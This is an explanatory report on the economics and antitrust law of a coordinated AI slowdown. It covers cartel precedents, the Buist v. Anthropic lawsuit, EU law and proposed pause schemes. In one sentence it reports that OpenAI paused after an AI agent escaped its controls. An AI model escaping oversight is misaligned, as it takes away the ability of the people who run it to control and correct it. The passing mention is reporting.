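The agreement that covers only sales nearly doubles the price but halves the firms' profit, because they spend 1,875 on capacity and use only about a quarter of it.

Three Norwegian cement producers sold through a joint office that based each one's share of the home market on its capacity. *Semicollusion in the Norwegian Cement Market* (Steen and Sørgard, 1999) found that this encouraged them to build more capacity than the country needed and export the surplus. The three merged in 1968, which removed the reason to compete for shares.

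Price-fixing can also increase research. Hyo Kang, in *How Does Price Competition Affect Innovation?*, studied companies involved in more than 400 American collusion cases between 1975 and 2016. The companies filed more patents and spent more on research while colluding, and the increase disappeared afterwards. Patent counts do not show whether the extra research was profitable. The companies may have been investing money they previously lacked, or wasting some of the cartel's profit on competing with one another.

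### How much of this applies to AI?

An agreed slowdown would reverse the arrangement Kang studied, because it would restrain research but leave companies free to compete on price. They could lose much of what they saved on research by cutting prices or spending more on sales staff, advertising or computing power for customers.

An AI agreement could easily repeat the cement producers' mistake. If it allowed each developer to train in proportion to the chips it owned, every developer would have a reason to buy more chips. A single capability limit for all developers, like the one Altman and Brockman proposed, would avoid this.

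The largest difference between these industries and AI is their customers. Few car buyers could tell how thoroughly an engine cleaned its exhaust, and British truck buyers did not want to pay for cleaner engines. Cigarette advertising added little to total sales. Carmakers and cigarette companies could therefore cut back on emissions technology and advertising without losing much revenue. AI developers' customers, however, pay for what a model can do, and many test models against one another before choosing.

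| Restraint | Would customers have paid for what was held back? | Competition from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaust equipment, 1950s–60s | Very little | Independent device makers |
| AdBlue tanks | Probably little | Other carmakers |
| Cleaner truck engines | Not in Britain | About a tenth of production, including Scania, which also colluded |
| Longer-lasting bulbs | Some would have | Small, cheap producers |
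| Broadcast cigarette advertising | No | Almost none, and the law bound newcomers too |
| Better AI models | Yes | Open-weight models a few months behind |

These markets also changed more slowly than AI does. A cigarette company that stopped advertising on television in 1971 was selling much the same product against the same five rivals five years later. If an AI developer stopped improving its models for five years, its customers could get everything it sold elsewhere for close to the cost of running it.

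The ban on broadcast cigarette advertising is still the most useful precedent for a slowdown required by law. It covered every seller, including newcomers, so no outsider could profit by ignoring it. It also gave the companies the joint restraint that Cullman had wanted an antitrust exemption to arrange. A law like the one Amodei proposed in November could similarly restrain American developers, but it would not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek.

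## Why does antitrust law suspect a slowdown that pays?

No law yet requires American developers to slow down together. If they agreed among themselves to do so, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 would apply. It bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Any contract restrains the people who sign it, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints.

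The Justice Department can prosecute companies and executives who break this law, as it did in the lysine case. A court can fine them up to twice what the conspirators gained or their victims lost, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

### What plaintiffs have to prove

Plaintiffs must first prove that competitors agreed. A company that slows down on its own does not break section 1, however much its customers lose, and even if it hopes its rivals will follow. Judge Richard Posner stated the rule in a 2015 opinion about the price of text messages: "Express collusion violates antitrust law; tacit collusion does not" (quoted in Donoho (2025), *Ten Design Guidelines to Mitigate the Risk of AI Pricing Tool Noncompliance*). He was describing firms that had not communicated with one another about their prices.

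Plaintiffs must also show that the agreement was unreasonable, and how hard this is depends on which test the court applies. Some agreements are per se illegal, meaning courts condemn them without examining their purpose or effect. Price-fixing and output limits among competitors are the standard examples.

Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs a restraint's harm to competition against its benefits. The plaintiffs must first show substantial harm, usually by defining a market and proving that the defendants have power in it. The defendants must then show a benefit, such as a product that none of them could have made alone. If they do, the plaintiffs can still win by showing that a milder restraint would have achieved the same benefit.

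The law professor Michael Carrier found that plaintiffs failed at the first step in 97 per cent of the rule-of-reason cases that federal courts decided between 1999 and 2009. The developers would therefore have a good chance of winning under the rule of reason, but would almost certainly lose if a court called an agreed slowdown per se illegal. Courts also use a shortened rule of reason, called a "quick look", when the harm is obvious. The defendants then have to justify the restraint before the plaintiffs have proved anything about the market.

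### Is slower improvement a limit on output?

Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause has the form of an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. If a court treated the pause as an output limit, it would condemn it without asking why the companies agreed to it. Felstead cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that output limits among competitors are ordinarily illegal per se.

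However, the Court did not apply that rule in the case itself. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sport, had limited how many football games its members could show on television. No college could appear more than six times in two years. The universities of Oklahoma and Georgia, which could have sold more games, sued. The Court used the rule of reason because colleges cannot have a league unless they agree on some things, such as the rules of the game. It still struck down the limit, because broadcasters got fewer games and paid more for them, and the NCAA had no good justification.

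AI developers can make their products without an agreement, so they could not ask for lenient treatment on the NCAA's grounds. They would do better to argue that a slowdown does not limit output. None of the steps Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in 2026 would cap current sales or raise prices.

In the four-firm example, however, a delay hurts buyers even though the price falls. If all four firms hold back a version worth 10 more per unit, buyers pay 28 instead of 30 but get a product worth 10 less to them, so they are 8 worse off on each unit they buy. The table compares the buyers' loss from the delay with their loss from the output cut. A buyer's benefit is the most the buyer would have paid minus the price, and the buyers' loss is the fall in their total benefit.

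| | Units without and with the agreement | Price without and with it | Buyers' loss | Change in joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output cut | 72 → 45 | 28 → 55 | 1,580 | +729 |
| Better version held back | 80 → 72 | 30 → 28 | 608 | −304 |

The firms also sell fewer units than they would have sold of the better version, so a plaintiff can call the delay a reduction in output compared with what competition would have produced, even though nobody has capped output. The firms lose money by waiting, but that would not be a defence.

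The Supreme Court has also applied section 1's standards to agreements about what sellers offer rather than what they charge. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, which wanted them in order to check whether treatment was necessary. The Court treated a refusal to compete over the service as no better than a refusal to compete over price. It also rejected the dentists' argument that patients would suffer if insurers based decisions on X-rays alone.

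An agreement to do less research is less like an output limit than an agreement to delay a finished product is. The research might have failed or duplicated a rival's work, so a court cannot be sure what buyers have lost. Judges apply the per se rule to a type of restraint only when experience has shown that it is almost always harmful, and they have little experience with agreements to limit research. They might have gained some from the government's case against the American carmakers over exhaust equipment, but the parties settled.

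A court would therefore probably judge a limit on training or research under the rule of reason or a quick look. The developers would face more legal risk if they agreed that nobody would release a ready-to-sell model before a certain date.

### Competition as the danger

Developers would presumably justify a slowdown by saying racing is unsafe. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics stopped engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do cheap and careless work and endanger the public.

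The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and rejected this argument without asking whether it was true. It called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court acknowledged that engineers' work on bridges and buildings affects public safety, but said that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

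Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more charitably, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who have bought nothing from the companies. But most people who drive across a bridge had no contract with its engineer either, so the second reason does not distinguish AI from engineering. The scale of the harm does, but the reasoning in *Professional Engineers* has no exception for very large dangers.

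Antitrust experts disagree about how much *Professional Engineers* rules out. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel about AI companies coordinating the release of new capabilities. One contributor thought the decision arguably bars a court from weighing safety against lost competition at all. Another thought the ordinary rule of reason could deal with legitimate cooperation, but warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

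The Court left room for professional rules that promote competition. Developers could argue that customers cannot judge a model's safety for themselves, and that common tests would help them compare models and buy with more confidence. This is a reasonable defence of shared evaluations, but it is much harder to use for a limit on pace, because any safety gain would come from restraining competition between developers.

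### Where profit comes in

Developers who slowed down together would be equally liable whether they made or lost money by it, because profit is not an element of the offence. In 1940 the Supreme Court said that a price-fixing conspiracy is illegal even without proof that the conspirators had the power to carry it out.

Profit affects how judges interpret the facts. In a 1918 decision about grain trading, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a good intention does not make a harmful restraint legal, but that knowing the intention can help a court predict the restraint's effects.

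Whether the parties stand to profit can also influence which test a court applies. For decades the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Ivy League universities agreed on how much financial aid to offer students whom more than one of them had admitted. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), an appeals court declined to call this per se illegal, partly because the universities were charities that said they were not trying to raise their revenue. It ordered a full inquiry under the rule of reason. Three years earlier, the Supreme Court had applied the per se rule to defence lawyers in Washington who refused to take poor clients until the city paid them more. The lawyers said that higher fees would improve their clients' defence, but they also stood to earn more themselves.

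A slowdown that raised the developers' profits would resemble the lawyers' boycott more than the universities' meetings. If the developers could show that the slowdown cost them money, they would have a somewhat better argument for the rule of reason, although, unlike the universities, they are businesses.

Profit matters more in proving that there was an agreement. Few plaintiffs have recordings of competitors making a deal, as the FBI did in the lysine case. Most start with evidence that competitors did the same thing at about the same time, which proves little, because competitors often react alike to the same events. Judges therefore look for "plus factors", additional facts that make an agreement more likely than coincidence. They ask whether the firms had a motive to agree, such as higher profits, and whether each did something that would have hurt it unless the others did the same.

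Both factors would be present in the four-developer research example. If one developer alone cut its research to the level of the best agreement, its profit would fall from $1.1 billion a year to $0.6 billion, but if all four made that cut, its profit would rise to $2.5 billion. A slowdown can therefore look suspicious both because it raises the group's profits and because a firm that slowed down alone would earn less.

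The Supreme Court reasoned along these lines in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of two Texas cinema chains sent eight film distributors the same letter, which listed all eight as recipients. He asked them to make rival cinemas charge a minimum price for films that his cinemas had already shown. A distributor that complied alone would have risked losing business to the other seven. The distributors largely complied, and the Court found that they had conspired, although no witness described any conversation among them. The Court considered it enough that each distributor knew the plan required joint action and took part.

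This kind of evidence is weaker when a market has only a few sellers, because each firm's best decision depends on what it expects the others to do. Even without an agreement, a price rise can be profitable for the group if every firm follows it, though it would have hurt a firm that raised its price alone. In a 2004 case about the price of flat glass, an appeals court observed that these two plus factors largely restate that interdependence, and it looked for signs that the companies had actually communicated.

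Defendants can also argue that the alleged conspiracy would not have paid. In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), American television makers accused their Japanese rivals of conspiring for about 20 years to drive them out of business by selling at a loss. The Supreme Court thought that the losses would have been certain and the later gains unlikely. It held that plaintiffs need stronger evidence than usual to get to trial if the conspiracy they allege makes no economic sense.

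AI developers could make the same argument, because outsiders such as Meta and the main Chinese developers could make an agreed slowdown unprofitable. But *Matsushita* concerns what a jury may infer from circumstantial evidence, so it would not help companies whose executives had openly agreed to slow down. The argument would also be less persuasive if those executives feared a catastrophe, because a company that might not survive a race has an economic reason to stop racing, even if it loses some revenue.

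Much of what the developers have said about competition therefore helps a plaintiff. Amodei's claim that coordination would not sacrifice commercial advantage suggests a motive. The staff statement of July 2026 referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which suggests that slowing alone would put a developer at a disadvantage. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* cite this remark, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

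A developer can answer this suspicion by giving its own reason for each costly step. OpenAI's pause in September followed an agent's escape, which would have been a reason to stop regardless of what its rivals did. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers sued the regional telephone companies for staying out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company had an obvious reason of its own to stay in its territory. Since then, plaintiffs have had to state facts that make an agreement plausible, not merely possible, before they can demand a company's internal documents.

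Felstead points out that a pause is more likely to hold if the companies commit themselves to it, notify one another of test results, verify compliance and punish defectors, but that each of these steps also helps to prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. The lysine producers' monthly sales reports both helped their agreement hold and helped to prove it.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

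Four subscribers sued on 18 September 2026, six days after the chief executives' public exchange. Their complaint, filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, as defendants (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs live in Florida and California (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

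They allege that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance.

They also rely on what the companies said about antitrust law:

- Amodei wrote on 12 September that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations.
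- Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or for legislation.
- The day after that, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew they were coordinating, because they asked whether it was lawful, and did so intentionally, because they went ahead without permission. No waiver exists, and no agency ordered them to slow down.

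The plaintiffs allege that a subscription is worth less when models improve more slowly than they would under competition. Like the buyers' loss in the four-firm example, this loss does not depend on a higher price. The plaintiffs want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' fears about safety are false. Huamani reports that they also do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even warned that AI could kill everyone if private agreements among the companies controlled its safety. These concessions do little to weaken their legal case, because they do not have to prove a bad motive and the courts already protect companies that lobby the government together.

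#### Did the companies agree to anything?

The plaintiffs have no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings, according to Stan. ChatGPT's longer analysis of the complaint, in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), mentions an alleged working group that has operated since July. Even if the group exists, its members may have discussed only how to test models or report security incidents.

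The July staff statement does not add much, even though the technology site Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed it as companies after it appeared. The statement asked for government support, which is lobbying, and the plaintiffs say they accept lobbying.

The September replies are more useful to anyone alleging a conspiracy. *Interstate Circuit* lets a court find a conspiracy when competitors accept an invitation to act together, and Amodei's essay was such an invitation. But the film distributors in that case received definite terms and carried them out. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed only a general direction, and nobody named a pace, a date or a level of capability. Stigler had given "directions of research" as his example of an aim too vague for competitors to agree on. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman were still asking developers to agree on limits, which would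 be odd if the companies had already done so in September.

Amodei's remark about a waiver can also support the opposite conclusion. When he said that certain conversations need the government's permission, he may have been explaining why they have not taken place. Altman's reply is more damaging, because he said the work could begin without permission. But he meant the work of giving the public confidence in the companies' safety, which does not have to involve slowing down.

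The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest, because Lehane did not name it among the companies that OpenAI had been working with.

Courts have reached different results when plaintiffs relied on public statements:

- The customers in *Twombly* quoted one telephone company's chief executive, who had said that competing in a neighbour's territory might earn "a quick dollar but that doesn't make it right". The Supreme Court still dismissed their case.
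- Passengers accused AirTran of using a call with investors to tell Delta that it would follow if Delta charged for a first checked bag. Both airlines then introduced the fee within days of each other. An appeals court ruled for the airlines in 2018.
- Other passengers accused the four largest American airlines of agreeing to limit the number of seats they offered, partly because their executives had repeatedly praised "capacity discipline" in public. A judge let that case go ahead in 2016. Southwest and American later settled for a total of $60 million.

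The AI executives spoke more directly about joint restraint than any of these executives did. But the airlines had actually charged the fees or limited their seats. When the four subscribers sued, they could not point to a model that any of the four AI companies had delayed because of the exchange. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's training delay came later, at different times, and each company presented its step as its own decision. The plaintiffs' case would be much stronger if they obtained messages showing that one company had slowed down because another had promised to do the same.

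#### Has anyone lost anything?

The government can prosecute a conspiracy that has not yet harmed anyone, but a private plaintiff who wants damages must prove a loss. Six days after the exchange, a subscriber still had the same models at the same price. To calculate damages, the plaintiffs would have to show when a better model would have appeared without the agreement and how much more it would have been worth to them.

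If they could do that, the damages might be large. Suppose an agreement delayed a better model by three months, and each subscriber would have valued the new model at $5 a month more than the old one. Each would have lost $15, which the court would triple to $45. For 20 million subscribers, that comes to $900 million, nearly a third of the $2.8 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic together might save in a quarter by cutting research compute by 25 per cent. Each defendant would be liable for the whole amount if the others did not pay. Damages depend on what customers lost, so the companies would owe the money even if the slowdown had reduced their profits.

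The request for an injunction faces fewer obstacles, because the Clayton Act of 1914 lets a court act against a threatened loss. The plaintiffs would still have to prove an agreement, and an injunction against it would not stop each company from deciding on its own to slow down.

The companies did not immediately comment on the suit, and there seem to have been no reports of a formal reply or a ruling by early December. Defendants usually first ask the judge to dismiss the complaint, and the judge here would apply *Twombly*. The public statements and Lehane's confirmation give the plaintiffs some chance of surviving that stage. Winning would be much harder without better evidence of what the companies agreed to and what it cost subscribers.

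### The European rule

The European Union's equivalent of section 1, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, bans agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements to "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An American plaintiff has to argue that slower improvement resembles an output limit, but Article 101 explicitly lists technical development. The European Commission relied on those words when it fined the German carmakers over AdBlue tanks.

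Article 101 also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. Public announcements can be enough to start an investigation. Fourteen container shipping lines promised in 2016 to change how they announced price increases after the Commission objected that the announcements might let them signal their intentions to one another. The September exchange could raise the same concern, though the Commission would also have to show that the companies had acted on what they learned.

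Good intentions are not a defence in Europe either. Ireland's beef processors had far more capacity than they needed, so they planned to cut it by about a quarter, with the firms that stayed in business paying those that left. In 2008 the European Court of Justice held that the plan had the object of restricting competition, even if it was meant to fix the overcapacity.

The companies can still ask for an exemption under the third paragraph of Article 101, which the American per se rule doesn't offer. They must show that the agreement improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restraint is indispensable, and that substantial competition remains. Developers could argue that their customers are among the people a catastrophe would harm. They would find it harder to show that only a joint slowdown could prevent one,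 particularly if outsiders kept going.

The Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue. For Anthropic, the maximum fine would be almost $7 billion at its third-quarter revenue rate, more than the $4.5 billion it might save in a year by cutting research compute by 25 per cent. A waiver from the US government would not protect a company from such a fine.

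## Could a slowdown be arranged to answer the suspicion?

Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver on 12 September. Three days later Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted an antitrust exemption and new regulation at the same time. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, describes the remark as the first public sign of the Trump administration's view, although Ferguson said he was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic. The FTC and the Justice Department both enforce antitrust law.

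### Regulation and an exemption together

Ferguson argued that regulation would create "barriers to entry" that protect the existing companies from new ones. An exemption would also let the existing companies stop competing with one another. The research example shows why the barriers and the exemption together could be worth more to them than either alone, if a fifth developer, identical to the other four, could otherwise enter the market and would not join their agreement.

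| Profit of each of the four developers ($bn a year) | No agreement | Agreed slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| The fifth developer competes | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Regulation keeps it out | 1.1 | 2.5 |

Slowing down together adds about $0.2 billion to each developer's profit if the newcomer competes, and $1.4 billion if regulation keeps it out.

But a slowdown makes entry more attractive. The newcomer would earn $0.7 billion a year against four developers at full speed and $3.75 billion against four that had slowed down. To keep it out, regulation would have to cost it more than $3.75 billion a year, and testing requirements alone probably wouldn't cost that much. And the outsiders that matter most, Meta and the leading Chinese companies, are already in the market.

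In August, Federal Trade Commission Chairman Ferguson said that competition among model developers looked healthy, citing their almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He was more worried about monopolies in chips, energy and construction. An agreed slowdown would mean fewer of the releases he cited as evidence of healthy competition.

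### Other reactions in Washington

The administration also called the companies' request "moat-digging", business slang for building protection against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 reports that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Publicly, Amodei had asked only for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Such a waiver would let developers compare test results, but not agree on a pace.

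Senators disagreed about the idea. Two Senate Republicans commented on it on the same day as Ferguson, and *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026) sums up the reaction as "Are you freaking nuts". But *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that other senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. There seem to have been no reports by early December that the exemption had become law.

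Other AI legislation was moving slowly. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of the bills would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a short document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Musk's AI business signed it, and so did the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that the companies accepted:

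- controls on what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

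None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so the accord is not an agreed slowdown. It does include Meta, which had stayed out of the September exchange and would have to join any slowdown lasting several months. If the companies later agreed on a pace, the outside auditors could also check that they kept to it.

The accord would not protect the companies if they used their regular meetings to agree on a pace. In the Supreme Court's 1940 price-fixing case, oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support its price argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity, because they had not obtained it in the way Congress had specified. The American carmakers likewise worked together on exhaust equipment with the government's encouragement, and the government later sued them.

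### Six routes to a slowdown

The suspicion depends partly on who controls the pace. If the companies control it, they can choose the pace that pays best.

| Route | Who decides the pace | Antitrust risk in the US | Could the companies profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company slows alone | Each company | Low | Unlikely, because rivals gain ground |
| Separate contracts with a common auditor | The auditor, on terms the companies accept | Uncertain | Yes, if one failed test stops several companies |
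| Formal pausing agreement | The companies together | High | Yes |
| Agreement with a Justice Department letter | The companies, after the Department's review | Lower from the Department, unchanged from customers and states | Yes |
| Narrow exemption by statute | The companies, within limits set by Congress | Low for whatever the exemption covers | Only if it covers pace |
| Legal duty to slow | Congress or a regulator | Very low | Yes |

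#### Pausing after a failed test

The AI policy researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme for coordinated pauses, which Felstead calls the most developed proposal of its kind. When tests show that a model has a dangerous capability, its developer stops working on it and other developers hear about the result. They then pause work on similar models while someone investigates and reduces the danger. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

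In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. Felstead sees little legal risk in this because there is no agreement. A conditional offer is riskier. If a developer publicly promises to pause when its rivals do, and they reply that they will, a plaintiff can call the exchange an offer and an acceptance, as the subscribers did in *Buist v. Anthropic*.

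In another version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but points out that one company's failed test still restricts another company's products. Separate contracts might not help much if every developer knew that the others were signing too. The eight film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* each dealt with the same cinema manager, and the Supreme Court still found a conspiracy among them.

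A legally safer contract would let the auditor stop only the developer whose model had failed. But it would be less profitable, because a developer in the research example loses money if it slows down alone. So the rule that one failure stops everyone creates both the extra profit and most of the legal risk.

If a failed test stops all four developers and stopping is profitable, a developer has a reason to fail on purpose. It could submit a model it had not tried to make safe.

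If the developers formally agreed with one another to pause, they would run the greatest legal risk, because a court may treat the agreement as an output limit.

#### Asking the agencies first

Companies can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The Department replies in a business review letter, which states only its current intentions. Customers and state attorneys general could still sue, so a letter would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing.

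The Department can also change its position. In 2015 it sent a favourable letter about patent rules to the IEEE, an engineering body that sets technical standards. In 2020, under a different administration, it wrote that parts of that letter had become outdated.

General guidance would reach more companies than a letter, but in December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and nothing has replaced them. On 23 February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The FTC gave algorithmic pricing, data sharing and cooperation over labour as examples of areas that might need it. Felstead reports that several respondents asked for protection for joint safety work by AI developers.

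The agencies do not seem to have published new guidelines by early December. Antitrust experts were still asking for them in mid-November.

#### A narrow exemption

Felstead suggested in Lawfare in March that Congress could create a safe harbour for safety cooperation, or copy the antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Copying the exemption unchanged would not allow a slowdown. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 let competitors exchange warnings and defences, but did not let them fix prices, divide markets or exchange information about "future competitive planning". An AI law with the same exclusions would protect developers that told one another about a dangerous test result, but probably not if they told one another when they planned to release their next models.

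Existing law on joint research has a similar gap. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, competitors that notify the government of a joint research project are liable for a customer's actual loss rather than three times that loss. In the earlier example of 20 million subscribers, this would reduce damages from $900 million to $300 million. But the Act generally does not cover agreements that restrict members' research outside the joint project, as an agreed slowdown would.

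An antitrust exemption that allowed a slowdown would therefore have to cover agreements on pace explicitly. The companies would then decide the pace themselves, and unless Congress set conditions, they could choose the most profitable one. They would also still be exposed to European competition law.

#### A legal duty

Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop whenever their models passed a certain level of capability, each would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with its competitors.

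A law requiring a slowdown could still raise the developers' profits. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that required raisin growers to hand over much of their crop to a committee, which kept part of it off the market to support the price. The Court assumed that the programme would have been illegal if the growers had organised it themselves, but found it lawful because the state had imposed it, even though buyers would have paid more in either case.

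Likewise, if a law limited the four developers in the research example to $10 billion of research, their joint profit would rise to $10 billion, the same as under the best agreement. The law might protect that profit better than an agreement would, because a company that broke it would face the government instead of a few rivals. American newcomers would also have to obey it, as new cigarette companies had to obey the ban on broadcast advertising.

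A state cannot protect the companies from antitrust law just by enforcing terms they wrote themselves. In 1980 the Supreme Court refused to protect a California system in which wine producers set resale prices and the state enforced them without reviewing them. A state that let AI companies choose their own pace would probably fail to protect them too. Congress has more freedom because it can amend the Sherman Act, but a law that left the pace to the companies would invite the same suspicion as an antitrust exemption.

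### Terms that would limit the profit

Five terms might make an agreed slowdown less profitable, or make it easier to tell whether safety was only a pretext.

Developers could promise not to limit what they charge for existing models or how many customers they serve. This would give a court less reason to treat the slowdown as an output limit, but it would not remove the profit. In the research example, joint profit more than doubles even though the developers never discuss prices. They would also have to keep prices and customer information out of their safety meetings, because agreeing on dates for cleaner engines seems to have helped Europe's truck makers agree on prices.

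If independent evaluators decide when a slowdown starts, the developers cannot start one for commercial reasons, such as being short of money or expecting a rival to release something better. But the evaluators are not really independent if the developers choose them, pay them and can replace them, because evaluators in that position have a reason to report whatever suits the developers.

**An end date** would probably limit the gain the most. A one-year pause saves money only once, and for Anthropic the saving would be far smaller than what shareholders would lose from a year's delay in its profits. It would therefore be hard to accuse a company of accepting those terms for the money.

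An end date would also make cheating more tempting. A developer that cheats on an open-ended agreement risks losing its profits from later years, but if the agreement ends after a year, there are no later profits to lose. A temporary slowdown would therefore need inspections and penalties, not just the threat of renewed competition. The parties could agree to renew it only if the evaluators still found a serious danger.

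Letting any developer join on equal terms would reduce each member's profit only modestly. If a fifth identical developer joined the four, each would earn $2 billion a year instead of $2.5 billion. The kind of limit matters more. If everyone may train up to the same level of capability, smaller companies can catch up with the leaders and compete on price. A limit based on each company's current share of chips or sales would keep the smaller companies behind.

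A slowdown agreement could require developers to spend their savings on safety. In the research example, the developers save $20.6 billion on research and lose $15 billion in revenue. If they had to spend the whole saving on safety, they would make a joint loss of $10.6 billion. Spending $5.6 billion, or 27 per cent of the saving, would leave their profit the same as under competition. Auditors would have to check that this spending was new and not relabelled ordinary research. That would be difficult, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell.

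None of these terms would save an agreement that a court considered illegal per se. They would help under the rule of reason, because plaintiffs would find it harder to point to a milder restraint.

The companies would also lose some of the profit that might help keep them in an agreement. For Anthropic, that would be a small loss, because its savings on research would be too small to outweigh the temptation to defect even if it kept them.

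### Does antitrust law deter useful cooperation?

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse", but they still propose a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that developers could reduce catastrophic risks by testing models together, sharing information and pooling resources, but that fear of antitrust enforcement may stop them even where the benefit is clear. Even a company that would eventually win in court can be deterred by the prospect of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

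Recent events give some support to both sides. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already working together before the September exchange, and six companies then agreed to keep meeting, all of this without an exemption. But subscribers sued within a week of the exchange, even though it was vague. A cautious lawyer would probably now advise the companies to say less to one another.

The lawyer Evan Miller takes a middle position in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Miller argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection and oversight.

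Most of the experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel also opposed having Congress pass an exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from the agencies would help instead. One contributor worried that technology would overtake whatever Congress wrote, whereas agencies can easily change or withdraw guidance. Another also wanted guidance but doubted that today's agencies would do the job well.

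Others thought existing law was enough. One of them suggested that a standards body could deal with safety, but accepted that fear of lawsuits might deter some useful cooperation. Another wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, because the major developers had shown that they lacked the right incentives. Only one was clearly open to an exemption, and thought any explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance.

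The U.S. Chamber of Commerce chose the panel and the question, and it does not name the contributors. It is not neutral, because it represents businesses, many of which buy AI and would lose from a slowdown. But its members also include companies that could benefit from an exemption, and the panel gave those companies little encouragement.

Felstead also opposes a general exemption from antitrust law for AI companies. In June he wrote that the case for a pause did not justify one, and that any protection should come with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. He and the exemption's critics therefore differ less than the word "ruse" suggests. They mainly disagree about whether Congress could write strict enough conditions, and whether the companies would still want an exemption with those conditions.

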